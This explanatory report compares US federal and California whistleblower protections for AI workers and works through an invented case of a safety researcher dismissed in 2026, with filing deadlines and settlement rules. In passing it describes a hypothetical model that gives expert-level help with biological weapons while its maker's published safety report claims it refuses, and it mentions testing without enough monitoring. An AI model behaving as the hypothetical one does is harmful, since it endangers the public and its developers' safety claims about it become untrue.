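Under the federal proposals, a worker must complain to the Labor Department before she can sue. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* supports this, provided that she can take her case to a jury after 180 days if the agency is slow. A commentary in the National Law Review also calls for access to federal court and a jury, on the model of the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, which protects people who report tax violations. That law also starts with the Labor Department, so these advocates mainly want workers to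 have a reliable way to move their cases from the agency to court.

Dodd-Frank instead lets workers go straight to court. Workers have reason to want that, since OSHA finds in favor of about one in a hundred complainants, although roughly a quarter settle. But OSHA investigates for free, which helps a worker who can't afford a lawyer, and she might get her job back before a hearing. Congress could let workers choose either route, as California does under section 1102.5.

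The National Whistleblower Center says the time limit for a claim under S. 1792 is at least three years, but that limit applies only to the lawsuit. Someone who relied on the center's summary could miss the much shorter deadline for the agency complaint, which must come first.

### Warnings when nobody has broken a law

Supporters and critics of S. 1792 can disagree about whether a worker should have to identify a violation. Sayidali and colleagues argue that federal law has for decades protected disclosures of a "substantial and specific" danger, and that courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic. They prefer this standard to SB 53's catastrophic-risk threshold.

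The choice between the bills matters for warnings like the one about monitoring at OpenAI, because testing a model without enough monitoring may not have broken any law. Under S. 1792, the two employees could have described both a danger and the company's refusal to slow down, which fits the bill's wording about a failure to respond. Under the Great American AI Act, they would have needed a breach of federal law or a generous reading of the civil-service reference.

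SB 53's threshold can also exclude harms that affect one person at a time. The whistleblower groups' letter describes a user named Adam who died after OpenAI's systems had reportedly detected warning signs, and the groups argue that no employee would have had legal protection for reporting such concerns externally. That may be overstated, because an employee who suspected a violation of consumer law could have used section 1102.5, though she would have needed to connect the danger to a violation before reporting it.

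OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* favors the federal bill over California's law because the bill protects more people and a wider range of disclosures while respecting employers' legitimate interests. The danger standard leaves judges with difficult questions about how likely an AI harm is, but it requires them to assess whether the worker's belief was reasonable, which they already do for hazards in other industries.

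### Public disclosure, rewards and a specialist body

Signatories of the 2024 "right to warn" letter wanted protection for workers who go public after other channels have failed. Neither S. 1792 nor the House draft provides it. Grassley, quoted by Whistleblower Network News, describes S. 1792, his bill, as covering disclosures to Congress, a federal agency or a supervisor. The House draft protects disclosures on the same subjects as the civil-service law, which can protect a federal employee who goes to a journalist, but the draft has its own list of who may receive them.

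The best argument for wider protection is that S. 1792 does not require any agency to act on a report, so a regulator may do nothing. As a compromise, Congress could adopt a rule like the one in the European Union's whistleblower directive, which generally protects someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to take appropriate action within a set time. Congress could still leave the disclosure of details that would help an attacker unprotected.

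Some advocates also want to pay whistleblowers. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* reports that whistleblower tips accounted for about 70% of the civil fraud money that the United States recovered from 1987 to 2023, or nearly $53 billion. The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in such programs. The figure is good evidence that insiders help the government find fraud, but weaker evidence for rewards in AI safety. It doesn't show how many insiders would have come forward without payment, and a warning that prevents an accident may leave no recovered money to share.

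Neither S. 1792 nor the House draft contains a reward program, but the House draft's penalties of up to $1 million a day could fund awards if Congress chose to create them.

Another disagreement is over who should receive reports. S. 1792 relies on existing agencies, few of which have staff who could judge whether a safeguard on a frontier model works. The House draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, license auditors and receive their reports. That would probably make it an appropriate agency for workers to report to as well. But the draft also directs the center to speed up the adoption of AI and maintain American leadership, and some workers may not trust an office with those goals to act on a warning that would delay a release. They should still be able to go to Congress or law enforcement.

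### Three gaps in the proposals

Sayidali and colleagues think the current proposals get most things right but leave three gaps. Bullock judged S. 1792 similarly in Lawfare's podcast *A Right to Warn*. He did not think the bill greatly favored industry and said that, at most, it "doesn't go far enough".

The proposals help workers only after they have spoken up, and this is the gap that affects the most people. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) says that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage disclosures to the federal government. The bill would stop a company from enforcing such an agreement against a protected report, but it would not punish the company for asking staff to sign one. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March report from the Government Accountability Office, which found that these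 agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced.

They would copy SEC Rule 21F-17, under which imposing a silencing agreement can itself be a violation. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in fiscal 2024, including one with an $18 million penalty. Congress would also need to choose an enforcement agency, since the SEC's authority concerns securities violations and the Labor Department would act under S. 1792 only after a worker files a complaint.

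S. 1792 covers people whom a company pays for their work, so it also leaves out academics and volunteers who look for faults in AI models without pay. A company can cut off their access after an embarrassing discovery, and reinstatement and back pay are of little use to an unpaid researcher. Gitau and colleagues also worry about contract evaluators, who may work for a separate testing organization. A law for outsiders would need to forbid a company from revoking access because of a protected report, while letting it remove someone who had misused that access. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to cut someone off.

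Sayidali and colleagues' remaining concern is equity. A court might treat the loss of a worker's shares as retaliation, or it might decide that the shares' value is too speculative to compensate. They want one sentence that expressly makes it unlawful retaliation to claw back a worker's equity or exclude the worker from share sales.

Another problem, according to Gitau and colleagues' July 2026 analysis, is that S. 1792 leaves out reports of state AI law violations. Congress could fix this by adding state law to the definition of an AI violation, but fewer state AI laws would remain in force if it also passed the House draft's override.

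### Objections from employers

Employers can reasonably object that S. 1792 is too broad. Fisher Phillips warned that it could reach every business that uses AI tools. A shop with a scheduling program could then face a claim under a law that Congress wrote with frontier developers in mind. Supporters can respond that the worker must still reasonably believe there is a violation, a security lapse or a substantial and specific danger, so a complaint about inconvenient schedules would not qualify. Limiting the bill to frontier developers would also exclude hospitals and banks, where a faulty AI tool can do serious harm.

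The burden on employers is a serious objection. Even a weak complaint can require months of lawyers' time, and an employer might have to take a worker back before any judge has heard the case. OpenAI said of the October dismissals that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". A company in that position would resist giving a researcher access to its most sensitive systems again. OSHA can sometimes order wages instead of a return to work, which would protect the worker's income without restoring her access. OSHA also dismisses more than half of the cases it opens, and the AIR21 procedure allows it to close a complaint early if the worker has not made a basic case.

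The October dispute gives employers a good example of why secrecy matters. Details of how a company's infrastructure works could help someone attack it, and a researcher may misjudge which details are safe to share. But the federal proposals protect only reports made to the government or inside the company, so they already exclude disclosures to outside groups and the press, as employers want. Employers have a better argument about disclosures to Congress. S. 1792 would protect a disclosure to any member, and it would not require the recipient to keep it confidential. A secure channel for technical details would address much of that concern while still letting a worker tell her representative that a danger exists.

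## December 2026: which claims a dismissed AI worker can file, and by when

In this invented case, a safety researcher in San Francisco assesses catastrophic risks for a large, privately held AI company that counts as a frontier developer under SB 53. On 8 September 2026 she tells her manager that a new model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon, although the company states in its published safety report that the model refuses such requests. On 15 September she sends the same evidence to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On Thursday 1 October the company dismisses her with immediate effect.

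On these facts, her claims all come from California law. She can use section 1102.5 because she reported a suspected deception, and SB 53 because she reported both a catastrophic risk and a false statement about it. She can also use the public-policy exception. Several federal deadlines still matter, because one more fact about the company or her report could make a federal law apply.

The dates below illustrate the general rules and are not legal advice. Anyone with a real dismissal should have a lawyer check each deadline.

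### The researcher's calendar

| Last day | What she would file | Open to her? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2026 | OSHA complaint under section 11(c) (30 days) | Only if she had also reported a hazard to staff |
| 30 December 2026 | OSHA complaint under the money-laundering or aviation law (90 days) | Only if her report concerned those subjects |
| 30 March 2027 | OSHA complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley (180 days) | Only if the company were listed |
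| 1 April 2027 | Labor board charge, with a copy served on the company (six months) | Only if she had acted with or for colleagues |
| 1 October 2027 | Complaint to the California Labor Commissioner, or a lawsuit for the section 1102.5 penalty | Yes |
| 29 September 2028 | Lawsuit for dismissal in violation of public policy | Yes |
| 1 October 2029 | Lawsuit for damages under section 1102.5 and, probably, SB 53 | Yes |
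| 1 October 2029 | Contractor complaint to an inspector general | Only if the company had a federal contract |
| 1 October 2029 | Dodd-Frank lawsuit | Only if she had written to the SEC before her dismissal |

The thirtieth day after her dismissal is Saturday 31 October. OSHA moves a deadline that falls on a weekend or federal holiday to the next business day, so she has until Monday 2 November. The two-year limit for the public-policy claim ends on a Sunday, and the table lists the preceding Friday for that reason.

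By early December 2026 the section 11(c) deadline has passed, and the 90-day deadline is less than four weeks away.

### When the deadline starts

The filing period for an OSHA complaint begins the day after the company has made its decision and told the worker. If the company had told the researcher on 17 September that her job would end on 1 October, every OSHA deadline in the table would fall two weeks earlier. Her last day to file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint would be 16 March 2027.

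California courts generally count filing deadlines from the day the job ends, as the state's supreme court held in *Romano v. Rockwell International* (1996). She could therefore have two starting dates for one dismissal. Counting every deadline from the earlier date is safer.

Each punishment also has its own deadline. If her manager had taken her off the release team on 11 September, she would have until 10 March 2027 to file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint about it. A complaint filed on 30 March would be in time for the dismissal but too late for the reassignment.

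Learning the company's real motive later does not normally restart the filing period. Suppose the company blames her dismissal on a restructuring, and in February a former colleague shows her a message from her manager saying she had to go because of the FTC letter. The message is strong evidence for any claim she still has, but it won't revive a claim whose 30-day or 90-day deadline has passed.

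A worker may be able to argue for extra time to file under section 11(c). The regulation for that law, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2005), allows it when an employer has misled the employee about the grounds for a dismissal. OSHA's newer investigations manual is stricter. It says that a false reason is not enough and that the employer must have hidden the punishment itself. One of its examples is a group layoff after which the company immediately rehires everyone who had not made a report. A worker who had made one may not realize for weeks that the company has singled her out.

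### Changing one fact at a time

If the company had registered shares and had made the same false statement to investors, the researcher could add a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint to her California claims. She would not gain a Dodd-Frank claim, because before her dismissal she had written only to the FTC, not the SEC.

**If the company supplied the model under a federal contract**, she could complain to the inspector general of the agency that bought it. Her warning about biological weapons meets the contractor law's danger standard, but the people she told may not be on its list of recipients. Her manager counts as a recipient only if he is responsible for dealing with misconduct, and she would have to argue that the FTC is a law-enforcement agency. Her case would be much easier if she had also written to the official who oversees the contract.

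**She is a contractor.** If she were genuinely self-employed, she would lose the section 1102.5 and SB 53 claims. But California generally treats workers as employees unless the company can prove otherwise, whatever the contract calls them. If a staffing firm employed her, section 1102.5 would probably still let her bring a claim against the developer.

Where she works can matter as much as her status. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the act covers only people whose employment contract is governed by California law. A colleague doing the same job from another state might have no SB 53 claim.

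**The model was dangerous but nobody had broken a law.** Suppose the company's safety report had described the risk accurately. The researcher would then have no section 1102.5 claim and, if the company were listed, no Sarbanes-Oxley claim. SB 53 would still protect her because her job is to assess this kind of risk. An engineer on another team who gave the same warning would probably have only the public-policy claim.

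**She went to a journalist or an outside evaluator instead.** Neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 protects a report made only to them. If she had warned her manager before speaking to a journalist, that warning would still be protected, but the company would say that it dismissed her for the leak. It would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for the leak alone. It might succeed if she had given the journalist confidential test results.

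### Late complaints and the wrong agency

If a serious illness or a disaster prevents a worker from filing, OSHA may add the days she lost to the normal filing period. If the researcher had a section 11(c) claim and spent 10 to 19 October in the hospital, unable to contact anyone, her thirty-day deadline could move to 10 November. OSHA is less likely to accept this excuse under a law that gives her 180 days.

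She and the company can also agree to extend a deadline. *Tolling of Limitation Periods under OSHA Whistleblower Laws by Private Agreements* (Garrahan, 2016), a memo to OSHA's regional managers, bases this policy on *Turin v. AmTrust* (2013). In that case, a worker and his former employer had signed a "standstill" agreement that barred either from starting a case while it lasted. The Administrative Review Board accepted his late Sarbanes-Oxley complaint because both sides had deliberately negotiated the delay.

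OSHA now requires such an agreement to be in writing, to show both sides' consent and to extend the time for filing the retaliation complaint itself. The agreement binds only the parties it covers, and Garrahan cites a case in which a judge dismissed late claims against individuals because the agreement covered only the companies. If the researcher also wants to bring a claim against her manager, the agreement needs to cover him.

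Without an agreement, it can be hard to tell a promise from a negotiation. If the company's lawyer writes "we are open to discussing a package", the filing period keeps running. If the head of research tells her repeatedly that she will have her job back by January, and she reasonably delays filing because of that, OSHA may accept a late complaint. She would need those assurances in writing, or at least a dated note of each call. She should also explain the delay in the complaint itself, so that OSHA does not close it at intake.

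Her letter to the FTC does not count as a retaliation complaint, because she sent it before the company dismissed her. A letter sent after the dismissal might count if it asked for help with the dismissal. The Sarbanes-Oxley rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) allow OSHA to accept a late complaint from a worker who mistakenly filed with another agency within 180 days.

The worker has to ask that agency to investigate the retaliation or remedy it. In the case of the man who sent forms to the SEC before going to OSHA, the U.S. Department of Labor (2020) argued that the forms were not a retaliation claim because they asked for neither. It also argued that he had not mistaken the SEC for the right agency, because he knew that OSHA handled these complaints. If the researcher reports her dismissal to a regulator, she should say that she wants it investigated and wants her job back,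 and she should also file with OSHA.

Mistakenly filing first with another agency that can order reinstatement generally does not excuse a late OSHA complaint. Suppose a robotics engineer, dismissed the same day for reporting a hazard, files with the labor board on 20 October and with OSHA on 20 November. The labor board can sometimes order reinstatement, so OSHA would treat her section 11(c) complaint as late. The reverse mistake is easier to fix. If she had acted with colleagues and went first to OSHA on 20 November, OSHA should refer her to the labor board, where she would still have more than four months to file.

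### From OSHA to federal court

In the table's example, the researcher works for a company listed on a stock exchange and files a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint the day after her dismissal. OSHA takes longer than the 60 days the law allows and then finds against her.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 October 2026 | She files with OSHA online |
| 1 December 2026 | OSHA's 60 days to investigate end |
| 20 January 2027 | She receives findings that dismiss her complaint |
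| 19 February 2027 | Last day to object and request a hearing |
| 1 April 2027 | First day she can sue, if there is still no final decision |
| 8 April 2027 | Last day to send the department a court-stamped copy, if she sues on 1 April |

The objection goes to the department's chief administrative law judge, with copies to OSHA and the company. By April her case is before a judge, so the copy of her lawsuit should go to that judge.

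If she had waited until 30 March 2027 to file, she could not have sued under Sarbanes-Oxley until 27 September, four days before the one-year limit for the section 1102.5 penalty. That would have left little time to bring both claims in one lawsuit. Filing early has no drawback for her and keeps more choices open.

The dates can also differ between defendants. If she adds her manager to the OSHA complaint on 1 February 2027, the 180-day wait before she can sue him may start that day, which would delay her suit against him until August. Naming every defendant in the first complaint avoids this delay. OSHA leaves workers to calculate these periods themselves.

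If OSHA is still investigating in late March and she tells OSHA she plans to sue, it may suspend the investigation. The case stays open until OSHA gets the stamped copy. If she then neither sues nor answers OSHA's messages, OSHA may dismiss the complaint for lack of cooperation, and she would have 30 days to object.

### Several claims over one dismissal

Filing one claim does not usually prevent a worker from filing another. Under the California Labor Code's *Section 98.7* (2024), the researcher keeps her rights under other laws if she files a complaint with the Labor Commissioner. The commissioner should decide within a year, but can close the investigation if she sues over the same facts in the meantime.

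Section 98.7 also pauses the time limits for suing from the day she files with the commissioner until the decision. The pause appears in a paragraph about complaints that the commissioner dismisses, so a company might dispute whether it covers other complaints. As a state rule, it would not extend the deadline for an OSHA complaint. She would do better to treat the dates in her calendar as fixed and rely on the pause only if she misses one.

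Information that the California Labor Commissioner's Office collects in an investigation can become public through a records request, although the office protects witnesses' identities. In a case like hers, the complaint should describe the warning but leave out the prompts or test results that would help someone misuse the model.

A Sarbanes-Oxley claim can move only to federal court. If the worker sues in a California court under section 1102.5, her OSHA complaint stays with OSHA, which may postpone its investigation until the lawsuit ends. OSHA should not postpone for an unemployment-benefits case, because such a case does not normally decide whether the employer retaliated.

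If the researcher had reported both a false statement to investors and a hazard to staff, she could take the Sarbanes-Oxley claim to court but would have to leave the section 11(c) claim with OSHA. If she sued, OSHA would consider waiting for the court's decision and adopting it. It should not treat the lawsuit as withdrawing the section 11(c) claim unless she clearly says she wants to withdraw it.

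Once one case ends, courts generally do not let a worker sue again over the same dismissal if she could have raised both claims the first time. If a jury finds that the company dismissed her for reasons unrelated to her warning, that finding may also defeat her other claims. She therefore has reason to plan the claims together, even if she files them months apart. A contractor claim needs particular care, because an inspector general can reject a complaint that another proceeding has already addressed.

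### What a severance agreement can give up

Companies often offer severance pay in return for a general release of claims. Suppose the researcher's company offers her three months' pay on 1 October if she signs within six weeks. If she signs before filing anything, OSHA will not review the agreement, and she may lose most of her claims, including those under California law. Under California law, a general release does not normally cover claims the worker didn't know about, but companies routinely ask workers to waive that protection. Even if she kept it, the protection would not help her much, because she already suspects why she lost her job.

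If she is considering the offer, she can ask the company for a written extension of her filing deadlines while they negotiate. If it refuses, she can file and keep negotiating.

Once she has filed a complaint with OSHA, a private settlement needs the agency's approval under most of the laws it enforces, including Sarbanes-Oxley and section 11(c). OSHA checks that she understands the terms, that the relief is appropriate and that nothing in the agreement discourages future reports. If the parties don't submit the settlement, OSHA can dismiss the complaint or, where it has enough evidence, issue findings against the company anyway.

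Several common terms fail that review. The company cannot require her to notify it before she talks to the government, or to give up a whistleblower award from a program such as the SEC's. It also cannot require her to state that she has never reported it to an agency. She has written to the FTC, so she would be lying if she signed, and refusing might reveal the report.

OSHA may approve a promise not to work for the company again, especially if it has a time limit. It is more skeptical of a promise not to work for any business the company deals with. In AI, where a developer may buy computing power from one rival and sell its models through another, that could exclude the worker from much of the industry. The investigator has to ask whether she feels the agreement restricts her ability to work in her field and, if so, whether the payment makes up for it.

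OSHA may also reject a penalty for breaking the agreement if it is far larger than the harm a breach would cause. It considers whether the penalty exceeds what the worker receives or what she could pay.

OSHA's approval of a settlement covers only the laws it enforces, but it will usually accept a general release. Settling her Sarbanes-Oxley complaint could therefore also end her section 1102.5 and SB 53 claims, without OSHA having considered what they were worth. She and her lawyer need to value those claims separately. A release cannot cover future retaliation, so if the company gives her a damaging reference in 2027 because of her report, she may have a new claim with a new deadline.

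Under Section 11(c), the law on asbestos in schools and the law on shipping containers, the Labor Department can settle a case with the employer even if the worker objects, as long as the offer is reasonable, and she cannot then ask for a review. Under all the other laws OSHA enforces, a settlement needs her consent.

If the company breaks an approved Sarbanes-Oxley settlement, she can ask a federal court to enforce it as a final order of the Labor Department. If the company breaks a section 11(c) settlement, she may have to sue for breach of contract, though OSHA can reopen its investigation if it had not yet decided the case.
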